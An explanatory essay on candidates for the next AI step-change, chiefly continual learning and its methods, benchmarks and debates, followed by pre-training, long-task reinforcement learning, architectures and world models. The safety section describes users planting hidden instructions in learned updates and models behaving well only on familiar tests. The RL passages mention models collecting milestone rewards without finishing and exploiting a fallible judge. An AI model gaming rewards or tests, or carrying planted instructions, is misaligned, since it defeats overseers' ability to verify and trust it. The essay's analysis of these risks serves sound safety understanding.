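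The size of a step-change is nearly impossible to predict until the method behind it has worked on a large model. The exception is the method's effect on loss, which developers can estimate from smaller runs before they commit to a large one. Once the method has worked on a large model, forecasts a year ahead become useful, as they were for several benchmarks in 2025, though they have been too low more often than too high.

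Predictability varies most among specific abilities. When a test exists and models have begun to score on it, forecasters can often say roughly how good the models will be in a year. They did far worse on problems that no model had solved, such as those on the Millennium Prize list. There is no forecasting record for abilities that nobody has thought to test, because no contest can include a question about them.

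## Continual learning as a candidate

Continual learning is probably the most widely discussed candidate for the next step-change, though Lambert considers such breakthroughs unpredictable. An employee with six months' experience is usually far more useful than a new one, but a language model starts every session with the same parameters it had at release, however many people have used it since.

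### What counts as continual learning

Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience after deployment, without the loss of earlier abilities. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of professional tasks, writes one step of the process as

(θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e)

θ stands for the model's parameters, also called weights, and s for whatever the system keeps outside the model, such as notes. The new experience is e, and U is the procedure that turns the old θ and s into new ones.

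By this definition, a system can learn even if its weights never change. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel uses a narrower definition, which requires deployment to update the weights. People disagree about whether AI already learns continually partly because they use these different definitions. The table applies the broader definition to several techniques that people confuse with one another.

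| Technique | What changes | Is it continual learning? |
|---|---|---|
| Long context | The text the model can read in one session | No, because the effect ends with the session |
| Stored notes | Text that the system writes and reads again later | Yes, if later work improves and old abilities survive |
| Retrieval | The passages a search adds to the prompt | Only if the system adds useful material from its own experience |
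| Periodic retraining | The weights, every few months | Only loosely, because the model learns nothing between versions |
| Updates from deployment | The weights, soon after the experience | Yes, if later work improves and old abilities survive |

Continual learning differs from periodic retraining in degree. Developers can already continue training an existing model on new data mixed with some of the old, instead of starting from scratch. If they did this every hour, using what the model had encountered in its work, most people would agree that it was learning continually.

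### An assistant with a notebook

Suppose a company starts using an AI assistant in January. The model's weights are frozen, but the assistant writes notes after every session and reads them before the next. By July it uses details about the clients from its notes, follows the house style and no longer repeats its early mistakes. Does this improvement count as learning, even though the weights haven't changed?

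The system has learned, if the notebook caused the improvement. To check, the company could give July's tasks to a second copy of the assistant with an empty notebook. An early system called CLIN worked much like this assistant. According to *CLIN* (2023), it kept improving over repeated attempts at simulated science tasks, such as growing a plant, and its notes also helped with tasks it had not seen before. The model inside the assistant, however, has learned nothing, because without the notebook it would work exactly as it did in January.

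The assistant can learn only what it can write down. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel imagines teaching the saxophone to a series of students who have never played. Each gets one attempt, and the teacher then writes down what went wrong so that the next student can read it before trying. Patel argues that nobody would learn to play from such instructions alone, however good they were.

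The comparison is a little unfair to language models, which already have many skills when they start work. A model that reads the note "this client wants short paragraphs" can already write short paragraphs. But a notebook is much less useful when the model lacks the skill, or when an expert's judgement depends on many small distinctions that nobody has put into words. The assistant has therefore learned facts and procedures, but there is little reason to think it has acquired a new skill from the notebook.

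The company could try to keep the full record instead of notes. In the public model Llama 3 70B, each token of context takes up about 320 kilobytes of working memory. If the assistant handled 100,000 tokens on each of 125 working days, the record would need about 4 terabytes. Newer designs use less memory. Most systems also summarise the record to shorten it, but summaries leave things out. Patel found that the coding agent Claude Code would often undo an improvement after summarising a session, because the summary left out the reason for the improvement.

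*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena et al., 2026) compares eight ways of adapting a model to four kinds of change: a new subject, a changed fact, gradual drift, and information that builds up as an agent works. These cases may need different solutions. A changed price is easy to record in notes the model can read, while a new field of engineering may require changes to the weights.

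### Catastrophic forgetting

Changing the weights is risky because the same weights contribute to many abilities. When a developer trains a network only on new material, the training program makes whatever changes reduce the loss on that material, even if they damage other abilities. Old abilities can disappear quickly, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Researchers described it in small networks in 1989, and Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports some evidence that larger language models may forget more than smaller ones.

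Keeping a network fixed prevents it from forgetting, but also from learning. Researchers call resistance to forgetting "stability" and the ability to learn new material "plasticity". Methods that improve one often harm the other. The human brain seems to manage this trade-off partly by dividing the work between the hippocampus, which stores new memories quickly in patterns that overlap relatively little, and the neocortex, which changes more slowly.

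### Replaying old data

The simplest remedy is to keep training on old material alongside the new:

1. Keep a sample of earlier training data that covers the abilities worth preserving.
2. Mix some of it into every batch of new data.
3. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss on the whole batch.
4. Test the old abilities, and raise the share of old data if they decline.

With replay, a change that helps with the new material but badly damages an old skill raises the loss on the old examples in the batch, so training discourages it. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) cites experiments in which language models kept their earlier abilities with replay and lost them without it. If the old data is no longer available, the model can generate its own examples, though it can't produce good examples of something it has already forgotten.

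Replay is reliable but uses a lot of compute, because part of every update goes to material the model has already learned. It also protects only the abilities that the replayed sample covers. A model has far more abilities than anyone has listed, and developers may not notice if it loses one they never test.

### Protecting important weights

Another method lets the model change freely where change does little harm. DeepMind researchers introduced the best-known version, elastic weight consolidation, in 2017. It minimises

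L = L_new + (λ/2) Σ F_i(θ_i − θ*_i)²

L_new is the loss on the new task. θ*_i is the value of weight i after the old task, θ_i is its current value, and F_i is an estimate of how much the old task depends on that weight. λ sets how important the old task is relative to the new one. To compute F_i, the developer runs the model on old data, measures how sensitive the log-probability of each answer is to a small change in weight i, and averages the squares of these sensitivities.

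Suppose a model has two weights, both at 0 after the old task. The loss on the new task is half the sum of their squared distances from 1, so the new task alone would move both weights to 1. If λ is 1, and F is 9 for the first weight and 0.25 for the second, each weight settles at 1/(1 + F).

| | Important weight | Unimportant weight | Loss on new task | Estimated harm to old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
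| Before training | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Ordinary training | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4.63 |
| With the penalty | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.43 | 0.13 |

The penalty prevents nearly all the damage and still allows more than half the improvement. But the estimate of harm is accurate only while the weights stay close to their old values. The method also treats each weight separately, so it can miss two changes that are harmless on their own but harmful together. After many tasks, most weights may be important to at least one of them, which leaves little room for new learning.

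### Adding small modules

Developers can also leave the original weights unchanged and train a small addition. The most popular method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), replaces a large table of weights W with W + BA, where B is a tall, narrow table and A is a short, wide one. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they contain 65,536 weights, about 0.4% as many.

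Switching the addition off always restores the old model, but while it is on, the model may do worse at old tasks. Transformer compares LoRA to sticky notes in a cookbook, which are good for adjusting recipes but wouldn't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual. If a developer trains a separate module for every job, the system must choose the right one each time, and what one module learns doesn't help the others. *Agent-Dice* (2026) tries to reduce this separation by merging weight updates to strengthen what they have in common.

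### Updating weights while answering

Most models finish training before they answer anyone. In test-time training, a model also adjusts some weights as it reads. Google's Titans design, from December 2024, adds a small memory network to a larger model that stays frozen:

1. The memory network tries to predict the incoming information.
2. A large error marks the information as surprising.
3. The memory network changes its own weights in response, and changes them more when the surprise is greater.
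4. The main model draws on the updated memory when it produces later text.

Google's later Nested Learning work extends the idea to networks whose parts change at different speeds, so that fast parts respond to new information while slow parts preserve older knowledge. HOPE, a model built this way, outperformed standard designs on several benchmarks, but it had at most 1.3 billion parameters. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the approach probably just makes a model forget a little less. Google did not test whether HOPE could learn new skills in realistic settings.

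If a system discards the weight changes from test-time training when a session ends, they work like a more compact form of context rather than as continual learning.

### Continual backpropagation

A network can also gradually lose its ability to learn. Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues showed this in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024) by training image classifiers on a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of object apart. Accuracy on new tasks fell from as high as 89% early in the series to 77% by the 2,000th task, about the level of a much simpler linear model.

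Their remedy, continual backpropagation, adds a little renewal to ordinary training:

1. Estimate how useful each unit in the network is, from how active it is and how strongly it affects later units.
2. Find the least useful units, ignoring any that are too new to judge.
3. Give a tiny fraction of them fresh random input weights.
4. Set their output weights to zero, so that they don't disturb the network at first.
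5. Continue training, and repeat.

At a replacement rate of one in 10,000 per step, the method replaces one unit in a 1,000-unit layer every ten steps. This kept the classifiers able to learn over thousands of tasks. However, the experiments mainly measured performance on new tasks, so they are much better evidence about plasticity than about forgetting. They also used networks far smaller than today's language models.

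### Results on language models

*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), by Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, presents one of the strongest results for updating a language model's weights. Their model contains a large set of memory slots and uses only a few for each token. When they taught it new facts, they updated only the slots it used much more for those facts than for ordinary text. Its score on a set of older factual questions fell by 11%, compared with 71% with LoRA and 89% when all the weights could change, although it learned the new facts about equally well each way. This is a large reduction in forgetting, but learning a job involves much more than remembering facts.

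On-policy self-distillation aims to transfer broader lessons from context into weights. It uses the same model as both teacher and student, but after a long work session, only the teacher has the full record of the session in its context. The student attempts a task, the teacher computes its own probabilities for each token, and training moves the student towards those probabilities. Nobody has to check the final answer, so the method could apply to work that RLVR can't easily reward. It also provides a signal at every token instead of once per attempt. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) used a version of this to teach one model several skills in turn without the earlier ones declining.

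A working assistant would need far more than a few skills. Patel discussed the problem in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026) with three researchers, including Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten. According to 张, in *我们距离RSI还有多远*, O'Neill said that both self-distillation and ordinary fine-tuning cause catastrophic forgetting after several hundred small updates. Reinforcement learning changes the weights very little, so it preserves old abilities better but adds little new knowledge.

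Some commercial products already learn from use. Cursor, which makes programming tools, has a model that suggests edits and learns from which ones programmers accept. It handles more than 400 million requests a day. O'Neill also said that Cursor tests new versions of its Composer model every five hours and releases those that have improved. These systems benefit from enormous numbers of similar examples. But an assistant at a single company might see a given kind of problem only twice a year, and Patel thinks current methods need far too much data to learn from so few cases.

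Stored notes avoid forgetting in the weights but can cause a similar problem. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) tested an agent that repaired code and saved useful instructions as it went. Instructions from one family of tasks sometimes made it worse at others. When the agent retrieved only instructions from the same family, its average score rose from 0.713 to 0.816. In a broader set of 27 runs, this approach beat a single shared memory by 0.063 and no memory updates by 0.055, which means the shared memory did slightly worse than no updates.

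### Benchmarks for learning from experience

An ordinary benchmark presents unrelated tasks, so a high score doesn't show that the system learned anything while taking it. Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, in *AgentCL*, argue that even many benchmarks meant for lifelong learning put tasks in a sequence without analysing how they relate. If the early tasks are irrelevant to the later ones, a perfect learner would gain nothing from them, and if the tasks are nearly identical, simple copying would be enough. AgentCL instead uses controlled sequences of tasks in coding, online research and language reasoning. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) says AgentCL is meant to test both memory and the ability to combine what an agent learned in different tasks. It is also meant to show whether irrelevant experience interferes.

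*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) contains six sequences of tasks, each with a hidden pattern that a system can discover only through experience. In one sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The tables have obscure names, and prices are in cents for electronics but dollars for other goods. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. The other five sequences cover software, radio signals, disease outbreaks, sales forecasts and poker.

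Asawa and colleagues run each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting afresh on every question. They calculate

normalised gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, out of a maximum of 1, has a gain of 25%, because it improved by 0.15 out of a possible 0.60. The second score in the table below compares every system with the same baseline, GPT-5.4 without experience, so it also reflects how capable each system was to begin with.

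| How the system keeps experience | Model | Normalised gain | Score relative to GPT-5.4 without experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | 22.3% |
| Claude Code, which summarises long histories | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | 19.0% |
| Mem0, which extracts and retrieves memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | 15.1% |
| Full history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | 20.1% |
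| Full history in context | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% ± 4.1 | 10.2% |
| Notepad that the model edits | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | 3.5% |
| ACE, which maintains a playbook | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | 4.6% |
| Full history in context | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% ± 3.8 | −5.6% |

Asawa and colleagues' results suggest that elaborate memory systems offer no consistent advantage over keeping the full history. Every system missed about three-quarters or more of the possible improvement. They conclude more strongly that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. The full history did produce the best result, but with GPT-5.4, Mem0 gained as much, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a notepad gained slightly more. The error margins also overlap for most of the leading systems.

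Like human learners, the systems drew general rules from coincidences, gave too much weight to recent cases and held on to early beliefs after feedback had shown them to be wrong. In the disease sequence, correlations with no causal basis seem to have misled them, and hardly any system improved.

Asawa and colleagues also separate stability from plasticity. They measure stability on the first question after conditions change, when the system has only its older experience to draw on, and plasticity on the questions that follow. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad was the most stable but adapted less well to new information. The same model adapted better when it kept the full history. An office assistant with a notebook might similarly keep following old notes after the company's procedures have changed.

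None of these systems updated its weights, so the results are not direct evidence about replay, LoRA or self-distillation. The sequences are also fairly short, mostly tens of questions, and the models predate the summer of 2026.

*Continual Learning Exam* uses newer models and more varied work. It contains 120 professional tasks, each with five levels, and an agent must pass one level to unlock the next. The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, cleared 47.7% of the levels and finished all five in 23.3% of the tasks. It is hard to tell from these figures whether the agent learned. An agent that never improved and had a constant 75% chance of passing each unlocked level would do about as well, clearing 46% of the levels and finishing 24% of the tasks. But later levels may be harder, in which case a steady pass rate could be a sign of learning. Separating learning from general ability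 would require a comparison like the one in Continual Learning Bench.

### How much does it matter?

Patel argued in June 2025 that the lack of continual learning was a "huge huge problem" and the main reason companies could not use models like employees. He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to build AI tools for his podcast. A model could learn his preferences while helping him write an essay, but it lost them when the session ended. He estimated that if AI progress stopped, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI video editor could understand his preferences after six months on the job as well as a human would.

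He also expected that solving continual learning would make models far more valuable very suddenly. Copies of one model could work in many different jobs and pool what they learned, which human workers can't do.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that current methods differ from human learning more in degree than in kind. Models are worse at judging whether they have done something well, and they learn less from each example, but both weaknesses are shrinking. He also thought many tasks had other bottlenecks. In mid-2025 models could not match programmers who had three hours for a task, and a lack of on-the-job learning can't explain much of that gap. Models have since completed far longer programming tasks without any updates to their weights, which supports his point about other bottlenecks.

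Lambert went further in Interconnects, arguing that continual learning as Patel describes it is a systems problem. If developers give stronger models enough context, good retrieval and access to a person's documents, the result should look like learning to the user. All of his articles totaled about 500,000 tokens, which already fitted into some models' context windows. He expected better context management in 2026 and something that feels like rapid adaptation in 2027.

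Continual Learning Bench partly supports this view, since keeping the full history in context was hard to beat. But even with the full history available, the best gain was only 25%, so more room in context would not have solved the problem by itself, though better reasoning about the history might have. Patel also objects that what a model learns in context during one session is unavailable to everyone else, even though 30% to 50% of a leading company's computing power goes to running models for users.

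Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed think agents should never stop learning. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says that nobody used to need the term "continual learning" because all learning is continual. Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. An agent's knowledge is therefore always approximate, and the agent has to keep adjusting it to the part of the world it currently faces. They have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn this way, which would mean replacing much of the current approach to training.

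The argument is convincing for a robot in an unfamiliar building or for a company whose procedures change every month. It is weaker for stable subjects such as arithmetic, where a frozen model can remain useful indefinitely. Sutton also calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. That claim goes well beyond the 2024 experiments, which tested whether networks could still learn new tasks and did not use anything close to a large language model.

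People inside the leading companies were more optimistic about existing methods. Amodei said in August 2025 that some evidence suggested the problem was easier than it seemed. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. By early December there was little public sign of this. Cursor's frequent updates are progress, but no widely available assistant seems to update its weights to learn a particular user's job.

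### Patel's revised view

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel expected continual learning to arrive gradually, as in-context learning had. GPT-3 showed that in-context learning could be powerful, but developers spent years improving it. Patel thought companies would release an early version of continual learning in 2026 and need another five to ten years to reach human level. He expected competitors to copy each advance, and each additional AI worker to add less, since the thousandth AI consultant would learn fewer new things than the first. He also found it "super implausible" that AI systems without a child's basic ability to learn could work out how to build one that had it.

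By November 2026 Patel had largely reversed this last judgement. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and then to equal the best human experts in every field by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he maintains that models still lack basic learning abilities, which limits their usefulness. He says GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't be his video editor.

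He used to think that AI would need to learn on the job before it could transform research. He now thinks that AI can automate research first, because much of the work has measurable results, and that the automated researchers can then improve how models learn. Someone who replied to his 2025 essays had already made much the same argument, drawing on *AI 2027*. In that scenario, developers first add frequent rounds of fine-tuning, and automated researchers later find something better.

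Cindy Wu, whom Patel answers in the same discussion, objects that the hard part is finding a measure of progress that a system can't exploit. Patel suggests measuring how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game. This would be a reasonable test of fast learning, but a score from a few hours of play would be weak evidence of whether the AI could learn from months of ambiguous feedback at work. If progress on these two kinds of learning is only loosely connected, automated research may speed up other abilities well before it solves continual learning.

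### What would show a step-change

To test for continual learning, researchers could give two copies of the same model the same job for six months and let only one learn. An announcement that a model "learns continually" would not be enough, because the phrase covers everything from saved notes to hourly changes in the weights. The table gives invented scores for a clear success on this test.

| Test | Both copies at the start | Frozen copy after six months | Learning copy after six months |
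|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks from the job, with notes | 50% | 60% | 85% |
| New tasks from the job, without notes | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Broad test of older abilities | 90% | 90% | 89% |

The second row would show that most of the improvement was in the weights, and the third that the model had lost little in the process. To count as a step-change, the improvement would also have to exceed what ordinary progress would have brought. If a new frozen model released that July scored 82% without notes, the company could have done just as well by waiting for it.

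Continual learning could arrive gradually and still be a step-change if it made progress permanently faster. The ECI might not show this, though, because what an assistant learns about one company would not help with most general benchmarks. The effect would be easier to see if developers merged the lessons from many workplaces into one model. Scores would then rise between major releases, and faster for models with more users. Patel suspects that these returns would follow a power law. If errors fell in proportion to n^(−0.1), where n is the number of working copies, an increase from 1,000 copies to a million would only halve the errors.

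### A model that changes after its safety tests

Developers currently test a model, freeze it and release it. If the weights keep changing after release, the model people use in March may behave differently from the one that passed tests in January. The computer scientist Yejin Choi, quoted in Transformer, warned that earlier safety tests "may not be valid anymore" for models that learn after deployment.

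Updates could introduce faults by accident. If each daily update independently had a 0.1% chance of introducing a serious fault, the chance of at least one would be 8.6% after 90 days and 31% after a year. Users could also cause faults on purpose. Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* suggests that they might plant a hidden instruction in what the model learns, which would spread to everyone if the developer merged the updates. Dwarkesh Patel adds that nearly all current alignment methods aim to make a fixed set of weights behave well, and that he knows of little research on keeping a model safe through constant updates.

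Bad notes in a notebook can also change how an assistant behaves, but the problem is milder because a person can read the notes, delete the harmful ones and restore an earlier copy. A developer can restore earlier weights too, but would find it much harder to identify which of a thousand updates caused the fault, or to remove that update's effects without losing what the model learned afterwards. If every large customer had its own version of the model, the developer would have to test each one.

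Patel suggests inspecting models every month or quarter instead of concentrating on their release. With quarterly inspections, even perfect tests would leave a fault that arose at a random time undetected for about six weeks on average. Developers could instead test after every update, as Cursor does for performance, but at one update every five hours they would have to judge about 1,750 versions a year. If 100 of those were unsafe and each had a 1% chance of passing by luck, there would be a 63% chance of at least one getting through. Continual learning could also produce versions that behave well only on familiar tests, so developers would need to keep writing new ones.

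## Other candidates for the next step-change

Continual learning would let a model improve after its release. Most of the other candidates would change how developers build the model, either by enlarging a training stage that already works or by replacing part of the design. Automated AI research could speed up the search for all the others.

### Larger and more data-efficient pre-training

The most predictable way to get a better base model is to train a larger network on more text, but developers also need chips that can run it. A group of closely linked chips has to hold the model's parameters in fast memory, and a model far too large for one group is slow and expensive to use. Nesov notes in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* that even the smallest group of Google's Ironwood chips has 50 terabytes of this memory. That would suit models with tens of trillions of parameters, about ten times the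 size of the flagship models when he was writing. Google and Anthropic both have access to Ironwood. Nvidia's comparable system has 150 terabytes but doesn't come out until 2027, and Nesov doubts that companies will have enough of these systems before late 2028 or 2029. Companies that rely on Nvidia could therefore be about two years behind.

Training such models also takes far more computing power. One outside projection is that the largest training runs of 2028 to 2030 will use up to 900 times as much as GPT-4's, or about 1.8 × 10^28 operations if GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25. Growth would then slow unless an AI company was earning around a trillion dollars a year. The 900-fold figure is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, since companies also need their data centres to serve users and run reinforcement learning.

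According to Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a 900-fold increase from GPT-4's scale would lower the loss from 1.84 to 1.74, removing nearly two-thirds of the loss that the formula treats as avoidable. But the run would need about 245 trillion tokens, almost exactly the number in five passes over the web's usable text. For any larger run, developers would have to find ways to improve the model more with each token.

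Repeating the same text helps less each time. In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained several hundred small and medium-sized models on repeated data and fitted the formula

effective tokens = U × [1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−R/15.4))]

where U is the number of different tokens and R the number of repeats after the first reading. Five readings are worth about 4.5 times as much as one, and 20 readings about 12 times as much. Even endless repetition is worth no more than 16.4 readings of fresh text.

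Developers can also have a model write new training text. The model might restate a document in several ways, or produce problems with solutions that a program then checks. A model can learn from text written by a similar model because that text can contain the result of a long search. For example, finding a proof may take a million tokens of failed attempts, while the finished proof takes a thousand. The next model can learn from the finished proof without repeating the search.

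Without such checks, errors accumulate. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that when each generation of models learns only from the previous one's output, rare kinds of text disappear first. In later experiments, keeping the original human text in the training data largely prevented this. Microsoft AI (2026) objects more broadly to distillation from stronger models. It trained its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 from scratch on the principle that "capabilities should be learned, not inherited", because it considers imitated intelligence quicker to acquire but harder to steer.

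The best evidence for this candidate is the rapid fall in OpenAI's loss during 2026. Mowshowitz points out a further gap between GPT-6.2 and OpenAI's next internal model, so the fall had not ended with the latest release. Sutskever, probably the most formidable critic, told Patel in November 2025 that another hundredfold increase in scale would certainly make a difference but would not transform everything. The 2026 results don't refute him, since better methods seem to have contributed a lot to the fall in loss.

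To check whether pre-training had caused the next step-change, a developer could apply the same post-training to an old base model and a new one. If the new one scored far above the trend, most of the gain would be due to pre-training. Comparing finished products can't show this, because their post-training usually differs too.

### Reinforcement learning on tasks that take days

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3. Their pre-training losses were about the same, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Developers would like to get similar gains on tasks that take a person days or weeks. Interconnects estimated in 2025 that models generated 10,000 to 100,000 tokens per attempt during reinforcement learning, and that these longer tasks would require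 1 million to 100 million per attempt.

The difficulty is that a right-or-wrong reward yields at most one bit per attempt, and less if the outcome was nearly certain beforehand. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average information per attempt is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

The table applies this to three invented tasks.

| Task | Tokens per attempt | Success rate | Bits per attempt | Bits per million tokens |
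|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest problem | 20,000 | 50% | 1.00 | 50 |
| Half a day of programming | 1 million | 20% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Research project of several days | 50 million | 2% | 0.14 | 0.003 |

The research project yields about 1/18,000 as much information per token as the contest problem. Learning that a whole program works may be more useful than thousands of bits about word choice, but the developer still has to pay for 50 million tokens to find out whether it works.

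A developer also can't tell from the reward which decisions led to it. After a success, the simplest method makes every decision in the attempt more likely, including the bad ones, and these errors average out only over many attempts. To detect that one choice raises the success rate from 10% to 11%, a developer would need about 7,500 attempts with that choice and 7,500 without it. The same attempts can provide evidence about many choices at once, but no company can easily run 15,000 week-long projects.

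Researchers have several ways to shorten training on long tasks. They can reward milestones, such as a working prototype, although a model may learn to collect these rewards without finishing the job. They can also save a project partway through and compare different endings. Ten attempts at a 100-hour task take 1,000 hours, but one attempt plus nine alternative versions of its last ten hours takes only 190. This makes it quicker to judge late decisions but not early ones.

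A model may also be able to do a long job without being trained on the whole of it. Interconnects suggests that OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes long reports, probably learned mainly from shorter browsing and tool-use tasks. Its ability to work for longer would then come from prompting and from letting it run. If short tasks teach enough of the skills that a long one requires, the low information per token in the last row of the table matters much less.

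When no program can check the result, developers can judge it using human preferences or a second model. In *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, an interview published by The Transcript Desk, Pachocki discusses how reinforcement learning is moving beyond easily checked subjects and towards longer tasks. A judge that the model can fool is dangerous in longer tasks because the model has many more chances to find the judge's weaknesses.

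Microsoft AI offers some of the best public evidence that reinforcement learning still has room to grow. It designed the training of MAI-Thinking-1 for log-linear gains over many thousands of steps, so that each doubling of the number of steps adds about the same number of points. This kind of scaling is much more promising for a company that has barely started to scale up a method than for one that already uses most of its computing power on it. The published curve covers science and programming problems with checkable answers, so it provides little evidence about projects that last for days.

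Jerry Tworek's criticism of reinforcement learning carries particular weight because he used to be one of its strongest supporters. According to *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), from the Chinese AI publication 机器之心, Tworek called himself a reinforcement-learning maximalist while at OpenAI and thought in 2024 that artificial general intelligence might arrive in 2025. He then saw test scores rise without a matching rise in reliability outside the laboratory. Researchers tend to choose training and test tasks with the same abilities in mind, so progress on the tests can be a poor guide to performance on the vaguer, more changeable problems that users bring.

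Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, told Patel that such a gap could in principle persist for a decade but probably won't, because reinforcement learning already produces some generalisation. It would settle much of this argument if a model trained on days-long tasks became far better at unrelated projects that nobody can check automatically than a copy given the same amount of training on short tasks. The copy is needed because more training of any kind might help.

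### New architectures and learning algorithms

In his interview with Patel, Sutskever claimed that AI was returning to an "age of research". He dated the previous one from 2012 to 2020 and the age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. His main reason was that models generalise much worse than people do. He described a coding model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second. He also compared models to a student who has practised for 10,000 hours to win programming contests but may be a worse colleague than someone who practised for 100 hours and has better judgement.

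He declined to explain what he thought the missing principle was, so he predicted where progress would come from without publicly describing the method. This is a good example of how much more insiders can know than outsiders.

Tworek has been more open about his plans. He founded Core Automation with Rohan Anil, who had helped lead pre-training for Google's Gemini. They mainly want to build a network with a built-in way of learning after deployment, which would be a route to continual learning. Anil also complains that transformers do too few steps of computation in sequence.

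A transformer has between a few dozen and about a hundred layers, and each token passes through every layer once. A model with 100 layers can therefore perform only about 100 successive steps before it has to produce a token. If it writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, it can chain up to a million steps, but the final output of each pass can return to the first layer only as a token, which carries less than 18 bits if the vocabulary has 200,000 tokens. Anil regards chain of thought as a workaround for this limited depth, and an inefficient one, because the model must write its tokens one after another.

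One possible remedy is to send the same information through the same layers many times. In October 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung published a network that does this with only 7 million parameters. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles on which many far larger language models had done worse. But she trained it on puzzles of this type, and it can do nothing else. This result doesn't show whether the same design would help a model that has to read, write and program.

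Ordinary scaling may also reduce the problem. Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026) describes a November 2026 OpenAI study which found that models could do more complex reasoning without a written chain of thought as their pre-training loss fell. Larger or better-trained models evidently make more use of the steps they have.

Other researchers are working on the learning algorithm. A group at Google DeepMind had a program search for one automatically:

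1. A collection of agents learns to play Atari games with a rule that is itself a neural network.
2. An outer program measures how well the agents learn.
3. It changes the rule so that the next agents learn better, and repeats the process.

The resulting rule achieved a record score on Atari and also worked very well on a different collection of games. It improved further when the search included more kinds of game. In this experiment, a machine found a better learning method than its designers had, though the games are small, simple worlds.

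David Luan of Amazon is among the researchers who would like to revise the usual sequence of pre-training followed by later stages, according to Palazzolo's *Why Some Researchers at OpenAI, Thinking Machines and Amazon Want to Change*. Anil wants to design pre-training and reinforcement learning together, because a network ideal for processing huge batches of text may be a poor choice for generating long attempts at a task.

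The case against new architectures is mainly historical. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that the shape of a transformer hardly affected its loss, and under Amodei's "Big Blob of Compute" hypothesis, most progress comes from computing power and data. Many designs have beaten the transformer in small experiments, yet developers kept returning to it. Anil accepts that a theoretically superior design is useless if it runs badly on real chips. Chipmakers have spent years adapting their products to transformers, which puts new designs at a disadvantage.

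Small experiments can also understate a new design's advantage. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, the avoidable loss falls roughly in proportion to C^(−0.15), where C is the computing power. Suppose a new design had the same loss at a small scale but an exponent of −0.20. After a tenfold increase in computing power, the old design would need only about twice as much computing power to match it, but after a 10,000-fold increase it would need about 21 times as much. To confirm a step-change, a developer would have to train both designs at several sizes and show that the advantage grows. A constant twofold advantage would be useful but would look much like ordinary algorithmic progress.

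### World models

A world model predicts how an environment will change in response to an action. In its simplest form it is a function

s′ = f(s, a)

where s is a description of the current situation, a is an action and s′ is the predicted next situation. Planning with one works as follows:

1. The system proposes many sequences of actions.
2. It uses f repeatedly to predict where each sequence would lead.
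3. It scores the predicted endings by how close they are to the goal.
4. It takes the first action of the best sequence, observes what happens, and plans again.

The last step keeps small prediction errors from building up over a long sequence. Yann LeCun, the best-known advocate of this approach, argues that language models lack a grounded understanding of physical cause and effect. After years leading AI research at Meta, he left in late 2025 to start a company devoted to world models.

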